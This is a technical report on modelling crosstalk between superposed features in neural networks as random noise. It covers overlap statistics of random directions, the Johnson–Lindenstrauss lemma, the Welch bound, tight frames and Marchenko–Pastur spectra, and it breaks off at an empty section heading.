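# Random-matrix and Gaussian-noise models of crosstalk between superposed features

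## What is crosstalk between superposed features, and why model it as noise?

Crosstalk is the error that arises when a neural network stores several features in the same dimensions and a later step reads one of them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". A hidden layer represents its information as a point in m-dimensional space, where m is the layer's width. If the layer represents more than m features, they must overlap in that space, so a measurement of one feature also picks up some of the others. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition, and they use "crosstalk" and "interference" interchangeably for the resulting error.

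Language models have good reason to superpose features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore point out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), as well as more abstract concepts, in a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

### Features as directions

Most theory of crosstalk starts from the picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out for how a layer stores features. Each feature i has a direction $w_i$ in the hidden space. When the feature is active with strength $x_i$, the network adds $x_i w_i$ to the hidden vector, so that with n features the hidden vector is

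$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n = Wx,$$

where W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns. The familiar evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the last step, from feature strengths to hidden vector, has to be linear. The computation that decides whether a text is in French can be as nonlinear as it likes. Nor does every concept fit the scheme: the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, lists quantities in language models that vary along curves or need several dimensions each.

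An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so when the number of features n exceeds m, some pairs of feature directions must have a nonzero inner product. Throughout this report, "overlap" means the inner product of two unit-length directions, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones, and −1 for opposite ones. A single neuron can respond to several features even when they don't overlap. Shi and colleagues show that if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the overlap is zero and there is no crosstalk.

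Overlap would cause too much interference if all features were active at once, but most features are zero on most inputs. A dog feature, for example, is zero on most texts. The models express this sparsity through a firing probability p, the chance that a given feature is active on a given input, so an input has pn active features on average. The number active on one particular input is k. (Elhage and colleagues use the sparsity S = 1 − p instead of p.) *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the regime of interest as having far fewer active features than dimensions and far fewer dimensions than features.

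### Signal, crosstalk and the Gram matrix

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of the hidden vector with the feature's own direction. This is a tied readout, because it reuses the direction that stored the feature. For unit-length directions, substituting the sum for h gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j .$$

The term $x_i$ is the signal, and the sum is the crosstalk. Every other active feature adds its strength multiplied by its overlap with feature $i$. Inactive features add nothing, so when features are sparse, the sum has few nonzero terms.

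The overlaps form an n by n Gram matrix $G = W^\top W$, whose entry in row i and column j is $w_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries are ones, and any nonzero entry off the diagonal can cause crosstalk. The n tied readouts are the entries of Gx, so the crosstalk on all features is (G − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Crosstalk would vanish on every input only if G equalled I, which is impossible when n > m because G has rank at most m and I has rank n. A network can only make the entries of G close to those of I, and the Welch bound, which follows from the spectrum of G, limits how close they can get.

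### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see all of this. Place the directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every pair overlaps by −1/2, so the Gram matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

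This arrangement is common in the literature. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) labels the three directions rock, paper and scissors, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues label them red, green and blue.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The hidden vector is $w_1$, and the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The first is the correct signal, and the other two are crosstalk on the inactive features. If strengths can never be negative, replacing negative readouts with zero recovers this input exactly. The function that does this, max(z, 0), is the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks.

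If all three features are active with strength 1, the hidden vector is zero because their directions sum to zero. Each readout is also zero, since crosstalk of −1/2 from each of the other two features cancels the feature's own signal of 1. No readout of any kind can distinguish this input from one with every feature off. In the colour version, adding equal amounts of red, green and blue doesn't change the hidden vector, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same hidden vector as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

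When features 1 and 2 are active, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The right features appear, but at half their true strength. The hidden vector has lost no information here, since Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that if at most two colours are ever present, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour. The halving comes from the tied readout, which uses one direction at a time and cannot correct for what the neighbouring feature adds. Noise models of crosstalk describe this kind of error, which a simple readout makes even though the hidden vector may well hold enough information for a better readout to avoid it.

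How often either error occurs depends on p. If each feature fires independently with probability p = 0.05, about 95% of inputs with any active features have exactly one, and the readout is exact on those. All three features fire together on average once in 8,000 inputs.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would adopt such arrangements by itself, so they built a model small enough to inspect.

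1. Draw an input x of n features. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random strength, uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest.
2. Compress it linearly into m dimensions: h = Wx.
3. Read every feature back along its own direction, which gives $W^\top h$.
4. Add a bias $b_i$ to each readout and apply the ReLU, so that the output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$.
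5. Score the output by its squared error, the sum over features of $I_i (x_i - y_i)^2$, where the weight $I_i$ expresses how important feature i is.

Training adjusts W and b to make the average error small. It doesn't force the columns of W to have unit length, but in practice a column's length is near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it drops the feature.

Whether superposition helps depends on the ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues left it out, the trained model kept the m most important features along perpendicular directions and discarded the others, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, a model of 20 features in 5 dimensions did the same on dense inputs, but on sparser ones it began to store extra features, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A bias of −0.2 also helps by removing any positive crosstalk below 0.2 on an inactive feature, though it also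 subtracts 0.2 from every active one.

Shi and colleagues work out this tradeoff in the smallest case, with a single dimension and two features that are each on independently with probability p and otherwise off. Storing one feature and always reporting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions causes errors only when both are on, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension is therefore more accurate whenever p is below one half, and much more accurate when the features are rare.

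The toy model has become the usual test bed for theories of crosstalk because its true features are known and it trains quickly. Its details vary from paper to paper, so numerical constants do not carry over from one version to another without adjustment. Liu and colleagues let features differ in frequency. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives all features equal importance and draws their strengths between 0 and 2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use on-or-off inputs and test only whether the output identifies which features are active.

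### Why exact geometry gives out

For a few very sparse features, one can calculate the best arrangement, at least approximately. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss into terms for inputs with no active features, one, two and so on. As p goes to zero, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss, and their crosstalk involves only pairs of directions. Finding the best W then resembles the Thomson problem of working out how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. In the trained models, the feature directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

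Proofs exist for only a few cases, though. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived a closed formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active on every input. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. For more than eight features, they conjecture that the regular polygon using all of them is a critical point if and only if the number of features is a multiple of four. The Thomson problem itself, on an ordinary sphere, has been solved exactly for only a few numbers of electrons.

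The calculation becomes intractable at realistic sizes. Guo and colleagues train models with 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, so the Gram matrix has about 50 million distinct overlaps. The one-active term that made the small cases tractable no longer matters, because the probability that an input has exactly one active feature is about one in 10²⁰. Every readout mixes contributions from dozens of features, in a combination that changes with the input.

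Large models can still have regular structure. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found small polygons and polyhedra, each in its own perpendicular subspace. But there is good evidence that the details of W stop mattering in larger models when all features are alike. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained a variant with separate matrices for storing and reading. In a model with 512 features and a firing probability of 4.5%, the diagonal entries of the combined matrix were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18, while the off-diagonal entries scattered around zero with no visible pattern. They then built artificial weights with the same coarse statistics but a completely different, highly regular fine structure, and these achieved the same loss as the trained models. The loss evidently depends on how large the overlaps are as a group,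 and hardly at all on which pair of features has which overlap.

Crosstalk is deterministic once W and x are fixed. Cowsik and colleagues justify treating it as noise because the output for feature i receives only the sum of the signal and the crosstalk, and has no other information with which to separate them. For that output, a complicated deterministic sum is as good as random. This argument applies only to readouts with that limitation. As Shi and colleagues explain, a decoder that searches for the sparsest x consistent with the whole hidden vector can, under suitable conditions, remove the crosstalk entirely.

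### What the statistical models assume and predict

The basic random model replaces the trained matrix W with a random one. In the standard form, used in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), the feature directions are independent draws from the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, use Gaussian vectors, whose lengths are close to 1 when m is large. The random directions stand in for trained directions that have spread out without any structure relevant to the readout, and are not meant as a literal description of training. Similar assumptions appear in older work on associative memories and on schemes that store data as sums of random vectors.

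The models also assume that features activate independently of one another, which removes any systematic link between which features are active together and how much their directions overlap. *High-probability guarantees* shows that a weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Its analysis allows the strengths of the active features to follow any joint distribution within fixed limits, provided they are independent of the directions. Real features often violate even this weaker assumption. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on word occurrences in text and found that "December" and "Christmas" acquired directions that reinforce each other, so the crosstalk between them helped the reconstruction.

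Finally, the crosstalk must be the sum of many small terms. An opposite pair doesn't meet this condition, because all of a feature's crosstalk comes from one partner at full strength. When many features each contribute a little, with mixed signs, most of their contributions cancel. The sum then has a typical size of order $\sqrt{k/m}$, as Li and colleagues note, or about 0.22 for 50 active features of unit strength in 1,000 dimensions. Many such sums are also approximately Gaussian, in which case a mean and a variance are enough to describe them.

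Researchers use these assumptions to try to predict how far a readout typically is from the true value, how many features can be active before thresholding marks absent features as present, and how reconstruction error grows with the number of features per dimension. Guo and colleagues also try to predict how many features a trained model represents and the critical width above which it represents all of them. Li and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for every decision in a family to be correct when all the decisions are based on the same hidden vector. None of these calculations can identify which two features will interfere in a given network, because random placement makes every pair statistically alike.

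## How much do two random feature directions overlap?

A noise model of crosstalk must start with how much the feature directions overlap. If the directions are drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere, the distribution of their overlaps has an exact formula.

### The distribution of a single overlap

Take two random unit vectors u and v in m dimensions. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so we may rotate the axes until v lies along the first one. The overlap u · v is then just $u_1$, the first coordinate of u. Since u and −u are equally likely, $u_1$ has mean zero. The m squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must therefore be 1/m. Hence

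$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot v) = \frac{1}{m},$$

exactly, for every m. The argument never uses the randomness of v, so the result also holds between a fixed direction and a random one.

The full distribution takes one more step. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) obtains it by slicing the sphere. The points whose first coordinate lies between t and t + dt form a thin belt, and the area of that belt is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(m-3)/2}\,dt$. With the constant that makes the total probability 1, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, the density is

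$$g(t) = \frac{\Gamma(m/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((m-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(m-3)/2}, \qquad -1 < t < 1.$$

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In higher dimensions the density concentrates around zero. When m is large, $(1-t^2)^{(m-3)/2}$ is close to $e^{-mt^2/2}$, which has the shape of a Gaussian with variance 1/m. Cai and colleagues plot the rescaled density of the angle and find it very close to normal from about five dimensions on. They also prove that the histogram of all n(n − 1)/2 angles among n random directions, suitably rescaled, approaches the normal curve as n and m grow, whatever the ratio between them.

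The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.036 for a width of 768 and 0.016 for a width of 4,096. These overlaps correspond to angles about 2 degrees and 1 degree from perpendicular. The expected cosine is zero because positive and negative overlaps balance, although Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, uses that term for $1/\sqrt{m}$. Roughly 95% of pairs overlap by less than twice the typical value. An overlap beyond ±0.1 is nearly three standard deviations from zero in 768 dimensions, where about one pair in 180 reaches it, and more than six in 4,096 dimensions, where fewer than one pair in a billion does.

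### Typical and largest overlaps

The typical overlap, $1/\sqrt{m}$, does not depend on the number of features n, but the largest overlap grows with n because adding random directions creates more chances for a rare large overlap.

Consider one feature direction and its overlaps with the n − 1 others. Apart from a slowly varying factor, the chance that a given overlap exceeds t in absolute value is $e^{-mt^2/2}$, so we expect about $n e^{-mt^2/2}$ overlaps that large. This number falls to one at

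$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{m}},$$

which is roughly the largest overlap that one feature has with any other. For the largest overlap in the whole set, the same calculation runs over n(n − 1)/2 pairs instead of n − 1. Squaring the number of candidates doubles the logarithm, and the answer becomes

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln n}{m}}.$$

Mathematicians call this last quantity, the largest absolute overlap over all pairs, the coherence of the set.

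| Directions (n) | Width (m) | Typical overlap | Largest for one direction | Largest over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.225 |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.097 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.142 | 0.201 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.086 | 0.121 |

These leading-order values are a little high. For the whole set, Cai and colleagues prove a sharper result, that $m$ times the square of the largest positive overlap is about $4\ln n - \ln\ln n$, plus a random term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The proof needs care because the overlaps are pairwise independent but not jointly independent. For example, if $w_1$ nearly coincides with $w_2$, and $w_2$ with $w_3$, then $w_1$ and $w_3$ must also be close.

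Both maxima grow only with the square root of ln n because the Gaussian tail is thin. Doubling the threshold t multiplies the exponent $mt^2/2$ by four, so n must rise to its fourth power to compensate. A thousand directions would have to become a trillion for the largest overlap to double. Fixing the vectors' lengths helps keep the tail thin. *A probabilistic view of latent space graphs and phase transitions* (2021) contrasts random unit vectors, whose inner products have Gaussian-like tails, with Gaussian vectors, whose inner products have heavier, exponential tails.

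### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument

Papers on superposition usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to justify having room for more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use it to support the claim that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the width. The lemma itself is about distances. As Jain (2026) states it in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, any n points in a Euclidean space of any dimension can be mapped into a space of order $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions while preserving every distance between them up to a factor of 1 + ε.

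The standard proof multiplies the n points by a random Gaussian matrix with m rows. The chance that the squared distance between any one pair changes by more than a fraction t is at most $2e^{-cmt^2}$, where c is a constant. There are fewer than n² pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is below $2n^2 e^{-cmt^2}$. Once m is a large enough multiple of $\ln n/t^2$, that bound drops below 1, so some matrix must preserve every squared distance to within a fraction t. Adding up failure probabilities in this way is called a union bound, and the same method produced $\sqrt{4\ln n/m}$.

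The lemma gives feature directions when it is applied to n perpendicular unit vectors and the origin. The vectors keep roughly the same lengths and distances from one another, so they stay roughly perpendicular. Solving the bound for n shows that a fixed tolerance ε allows on the order of $e^{cm\varepsilon^2}$ directions, which is exponential in m.

At realistic widths, the exponential guarantee can be weak. In a common version of the lemma, m must exceed $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. Luisto calculates that this version guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions with overlaps below one third, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. For a tolerance of 0.1, the width must reach 29,748 before the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions. Part of this weakness comes from converting distances to overlaps, since preserving distances to within ε only keeps overlaps below about 2ε. The exact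 distribution gives less pessimistic estimates, but they also depend heavily on the width. Among 20 random directions in 768 dimensions, about one pair on average has an overlap beyond ±0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 random directions have fewer than one such pair on average.

### A worst case mistaken for a typical one

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how much depends on using the right quantity. The post *Some costs of superposition* set out to estimate how many features can be active at once. It took the tolerance from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, $\sqrt{8\ln n/m}$, as the typical noise that one active feature causes on another. (The post writes m for features and n for neurons, the reverse of the notation here.) With k features active, the contributions add like the steps of a random walk, so the total noise is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. Requiring it to stay below a signal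 of 1 gives

$$k < \frac{m}{8 \ln n}.$$

A commenter replied that the root-mean-square overlap between random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{m}$, with no logarithm, which changes the condition on the number of active features $k$ to $k < m$. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the post's formula gives a noise per feature of 0.32, but the true typical value is 0.036. The correction raises the limit from about 10 active features to 768.

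Another reader showed the problem with a smaller example. For 100 features in 100 neurons, the formula gives a maximum of 2.7 active features, but the 100 feature directions can all be perpendicular, so all 100 features can be active without crosstalk. The post's author conceded that the lemma gives something closer to a worst case, and that they had wrongly assumed the typical case had the same order of magnitude when there are many features.

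The commenter was right that the noise calculation should use the typical overlap, $1/\sqrt{m}$. The variances of the terms in a random-walk sum add, and the typical overlap sets the variance of each term. But k < m only keeps the root-mean-square crosstalk on a readout below the signal. If all n readouts must be correct on the same input, the condition must again include a logarithm.

Both maxima describe overlap between pairs of features. The largest overlap for one direction determines the strongest false reading that a feature produces anywhere when it alone is active. Coherence bounds the interference between any two features in the set. The author made a similar distinction in the discussion, suggesting the typical case for adding up noise and the worst case for deciding how many features fit. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a later post co-written by the same author, estimates typical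 and worst-case errors separately, and the logarithm appears only in the worst-case estimate.

### Sixteen thousand directions against ten trillion

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark of artificial hidden vectors for testing sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to recover feature directions from hidden vectors. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For this benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed to estimate how crowded a real model's feature directions would be. They measure superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute overlap with any other feature and averaging over all features.

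The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in m dimensions follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2. If F is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that one of n random directions has a largest absolute overlap below x is $F(x^2)^{n-1}$. This is exact because, once one direction is fixed, its overlaps with the other n − 1 independent directions are independent of each other. Integrating gives an average largest overlap of about 0.15 for the benchmark.

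Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the benchmark's features overlap substantially more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model, and roughly as much as a billion features would in about 2,000 dimensions. The exact formula supports both comparisons. It gives about 0.083 for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, a little over half the benchmark's value, and about 0.14 for a billion in 2,048. They also report that the overlap for ten trillion directions falls below 0.1 once the width reaches 6,000, which agrees with $\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$.

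However, their shortcut formula, $\sqrt{\ln n/m}$, omits the factor of 2 inside the square root and gives 0.11 for the benchmark instead of 0.15. This error doesn't affect the comparisons, which use the exact distribution, or the broader point that width matters much more than the number of features. Increasing the benchmark's 16,384 features a hundredfold at the same width would raise the average largest overlap only from 0.15 to about 0.18.

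They also argue, from bounds on sphere packing, that an optimal arrangement would do no better than a random one in any practical setting. That claim is too strong at the benchmark's scale. Luisto tried three ways of generating directions: sampling them at random, projecting perpendicular vectors down from a higher dimension, and pushing vectors apart by gradient descent. In the best set of 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, no pair overlapped by more than 0.082, whereas random placement would give a maximum overlap of about 0.20. Packing arguments based on area cannot rule out such a set, since Luisto finds that area alone would leave room for more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions in 768 dimensions with overlaps below 0.1.

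Jain proves a sharper form of the lemma that helps explain the discrepancy. It replaces the ln n in the required dimension by $\ln(2+\varepsilon^2 n)$. Applied to perpendicular vectors, it implies that some placement keeps every overlap below a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 + n/m)}{m}}.$$

Jain's theorem uses the number of features per dimension where the random formula uses the total number of features. This lowers the logarithm from 9.0 to 2.5 for 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, but only from 30 to 21 for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so these figures don't translate directly into overlaps, but they suggest that careful placement helps most when there are few features per dimension.

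### From pairs of directions to sums

A sum of many feature directions can be hard to read even when every pair is nearly perpendicular. With the benchmark's dimensions, random placement and unit strengths, ten active features chosen at random produce crosstalk of about $\sqrt{10/768} = 0.11$ on any other feature. But if the ten active features are the ones with the largest positive overlaps with some absent feature i, each overlap is about 0.12 or more, and together they exceed 1.2. The tied readout of feature i is then higher than if feature i had been active by itself, although no single overlap is close to 1. A bound on pairwise overlaps allows this, because with coherence μ, the crosstalk from k active features can be as large as kμ.

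Crosstalk depends as much on the number of active features as on the width, even when the signs are mixed and most contributions cancel. On average, 34 of the benchmark's features are active, about 0.2% of the total, so with unit strengths the crosstalk is about $\sqrt{34/768} = 0.21$. If ten trillion features in 8,192 dimensions fired at the same rate, about 20 billion would be active on each input, and the crosstalk would be about 1,600 times the signal. The wider layer's lower overlaps therefore help only if its features are far sparser.

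Computing with superposed features is harder than storing them. *Circuits in Superposition 2* studies a construction that packs many small circuits into one large network, with only a few circuits active on any input. The number of features the network can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can run over several layers grows only with the square of the width. Active circuits leave small errors in the readouts of inactive ones. The weights of the inactive circuits remain in the network, so the next layer can carry those errors back into the active circuits.

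## What does the spectrum of the Gram matrix say about total crosstalk?

When there are more features than dimensions, any single overlap can be zero, but the overlaps cannot all be small. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G determine how small they can be as a group. An eigenvector of G is a pattern of feature strengths that the tied readout only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectrum of G is the list of all n eigenvalues.

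Squared overlaps are the natural quantity to sum because they give the squared error of the tied readout. If the features are independent, each with mean zero and variance s, the crosstalk on feature i has expected square $s\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, and the total over all features is s times the sum of all squared overlaps. Real features are mostly zero and otherwise positive, so their means are not zero, but a constant offset on each readout cancels the effect of the means, leaving only the variances.

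### The least possible total

For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal of G consists of n ones, so the rest of the matrix contributes

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \sum_{a} \lambda_a^2 - n,$$

where each pair of features counts twice, once for the crosstalk in each direction.

Two facts restrict the eigenvalues. G has rank at most m, so at most m of them are nonzero, and they add up to n, the sum of the diagonal entries. The mean of these m eigenvalues is therefore n/m. If V is their variance, their squares add up to $m\left[(n/m)^2 + V\right]$, and the total squared overlap becomes

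$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{n(n-m)}{m} + mV.$$

The first term depends only on the number of features and the width. The second is the amount added by an uneven spectrum. Since V cannot be negative, no arrangement of unit-length directions has a total below n(n − m)/m.

Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the least possible mean squared overlap,

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

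which is the Welch bound. The largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one, so the square root of this expression is also a lower limit on the coherence of the set. As Haikin, Gavish and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding*, recount, the bound came out of the development of code-division multiple access, a scheme in which n users share a channel by means of code sequences of length m, and overlap between the sequences causes interference between the users.

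The three directions at 120 degrees meet the bound. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 0, whose squares add up to 4.5. Subtracting n = 3 leaves 1.5, the sum of the squares of the six off-diagonal entries, each ±1/2.

For large n, the Welch bound is close to 1/m, the mean squared overlap of random directions. Optimal placement can therefore reduce the total crosstalk only to (n − m)/(n − 1) times its expected value for random directions.

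### Tight frames

An arrangement reaches the minimum exactly when all m nonzero eigenvalues equal n/m. Such a set of directions is called a tight frame, and an equivalent condition is $WW^\top = (n/m)I$. The features then cover every direction in the hidden space equally, since the squared inner products of any unit vector with the n feature directions sum to n/m.

Tight frames of unit vectors exist for every n ≥ m. In the plane, the corners of any regular polygon form one. Haikin and colleagues give a general way to construct complex ones from any m rows of an n by n Fourier matrix, and sines and cosines can be used to construct real ones.

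A tight frame also gives every feature the same total crosstalk. Its Gram matrix satisfies $G^2 = (n/m)G$, and the diagonal entries of this equation show that each feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to n/m − 1. The condition does not determine how that sum is divided among the other features. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours with an overlap of 0.31 and two with an overlap of −0.81. Shi and colleagues calculate that the squared overlaps between different features total 7.5 over the whole matrix, which is the minimum for five features in two dimensions. The largest overlap, 0.81 in magnitude, is still well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

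A more extreme example consists of several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. With four copies, n = 4m, and every feature has three exact duplicates and is perpendicular to the rest. This is a tight frame with the least possible total crosstalk, but as Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) point out in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, no readout can distinguish which of two duplicates is active. Haikin and colleagues make the same point about communication codes, where a low average over the whole set doesn't help a user whose code duplicates someone else's.

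### When all overlaps can be equal

The coherence reaches its lower limit only if the directions form a tight frame and every pair overlaps by the same absolute amount. Such sets are called equiangular tight frames, and they are rare. The 120-degree arrangement is one example.

Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, explain why their size has a ceiling. Replace each direction $w_i$ by the m by m matrix $w_i w_i^\top$. The inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of the two directions. If all overlaps have absolute value α < 1, the table of these inner products has ones on the diagonal and α² everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1 − α² and 1 + (n − 1)α², all positive, so the n matrices are linearly independent. But symmetric m by m matrices have only m(m + 1)/2 free entries, and hence

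$$n \le \frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

Three directions in the plane reach this ceiling, as do 6 directions in three dimensions, 28 in seven and 276 in twenty-three. In 47 dimensions, no equiangular tight frame reaches it. Below the ceiling, Fickus and Mixon list further conditions. Leaving aside the simplest cases and the case n = 2m, both

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(n-1)}{n-m}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{(n-m)(n-1)}{m}}$$

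must be odd integers. For 28 directions in seven dimensions they are 3 and 9.

These conditions rule out both of the large examples from the discussion of pairwise overlaps. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the number of features is well below the ceiling of 295,296, but the first square root is about 28.4, which is not an integer. With ten trillion features in 8,192 dimensions, the number of features far exceeds the ceiling of about 34 million.

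With complex numbers, the maximum number of vectors rises to m², and much less is known about which smaller sizes are possible. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026) proved in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames* that no such frame has a size strictly between m² − m + 1 and m², using an argument that originated in an internal OpenAI model. Ordinary networks have real hidden vectors, so the conditions for real frames are the ones that apply to superposition.

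Any tight frame minimises total crosstalk, whether or not its overlaps are equal. The rarity of equiangular tight frames therefore affects worst-case guarantees but not the minimum total.

### Random directions and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Random directions cover the hidden space nearly evenly when there are enough of them. *Geometric Perspective on Concentration Phenomena in Frame Theory* (2026) proves that, in a fixed number of dimensions, random vectors of equal length come arbitrarily close to a tight frame as their number grows, with overwhelming probability. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), for a given number of features per dimension, c = n/m, the remaining unevenness follows a law Marchenko and Pastur established in 1967.

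Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, state the law for the Gram matrix of Gaussian vectors, and rescaling those vectors to unit length doesn't change the limit. As n and m grow with c fixed above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues of G are exactly zero. The other m eigenvalues spread out with density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (\sqrt{c} \pm 1)^2,$$

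between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. Their mean is c and their variance is also c.

With 4,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, c = 4, and a tight frame would have 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 4. With random placement, they range from about 1 to about 9, and their density peaks at 1.8, well below the mean, with a long upper tail. The most crowded direction in the hidden space thus carries about nine times as much of the features' squared length as the emptiest one. The squares of the nonzero eigenvalues average 4² + 4 = 20, so they add up to 20,000. Subtracting n = 4,000 leaves a total squared overlap of 16,000, compared with 12,000 for the tight frame.

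The difference of 4,000 comes entirely from the variance of the eigenvalues, the term mV in the formula for the total. One can find its size without the limiting law. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so the expected total is n(n − 1)/m. Subtracting the minimum n(n − m)/m leaves

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{m} - \frac{n(n-m)}{m} = n\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

or just under one unit per feature, whatever the width. As a share of the random total, this excess is (m − 1)/(n − 1), or about m/n. It is a quarter of the total at four features per dimension and a tenth at ten. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions it is less than 5%, so even a perfect arrangement would remove very little of the total crosstalk.

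The edges of the spectrum converge more slowly. Relative to the mean, they lie at $(1 \pm 1/\sqrt{c})^2$, so at 100 features per dimension the eigenvalues still range from 81 to 121. The total is less sensitive to this spread because it depends on the variance of the eigenvalues, which is only $1/c$ times the squared mean.

The law describes random matrices, and trained networks may depart from it. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) found strong departures in the loss Hessians of trained networks, though these are different from feature Gram matrices.

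### The spectrum of the active features

Only the k active features contribute to crosstalk on a given input, and Haikin and colleagues study the k by k Gram matrix of a randomly chosen subset of that size. Its eigenvalues have mean 1, and their variance, averaged over subsets, is k − 1 times the mean squared overlap of the full set. Tight frames also minimise this variance, but again only to about 1 − m/n times its value for random directions.

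For random directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law applies to the active subset with k in place of n. If k is smaller than m, the eigenvalues lie roughly between $(1 - \sqrt{k/m})^2$ and $(1 + \sqrt{k/m})^2$. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, they range from 0.62 to 1.46. The active directions are therefore close to perpendicular as a group, even though the full set of 16,384 directions is far from it. Given the identities of the 34 active features, a decoder could solve for their strengths exactly, and small errors in the hidden vector would grow only slightly. Identifying the active features is the hard part, and a linear readout cannot adapt to which features are active.

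### Tied and untied linear readouts

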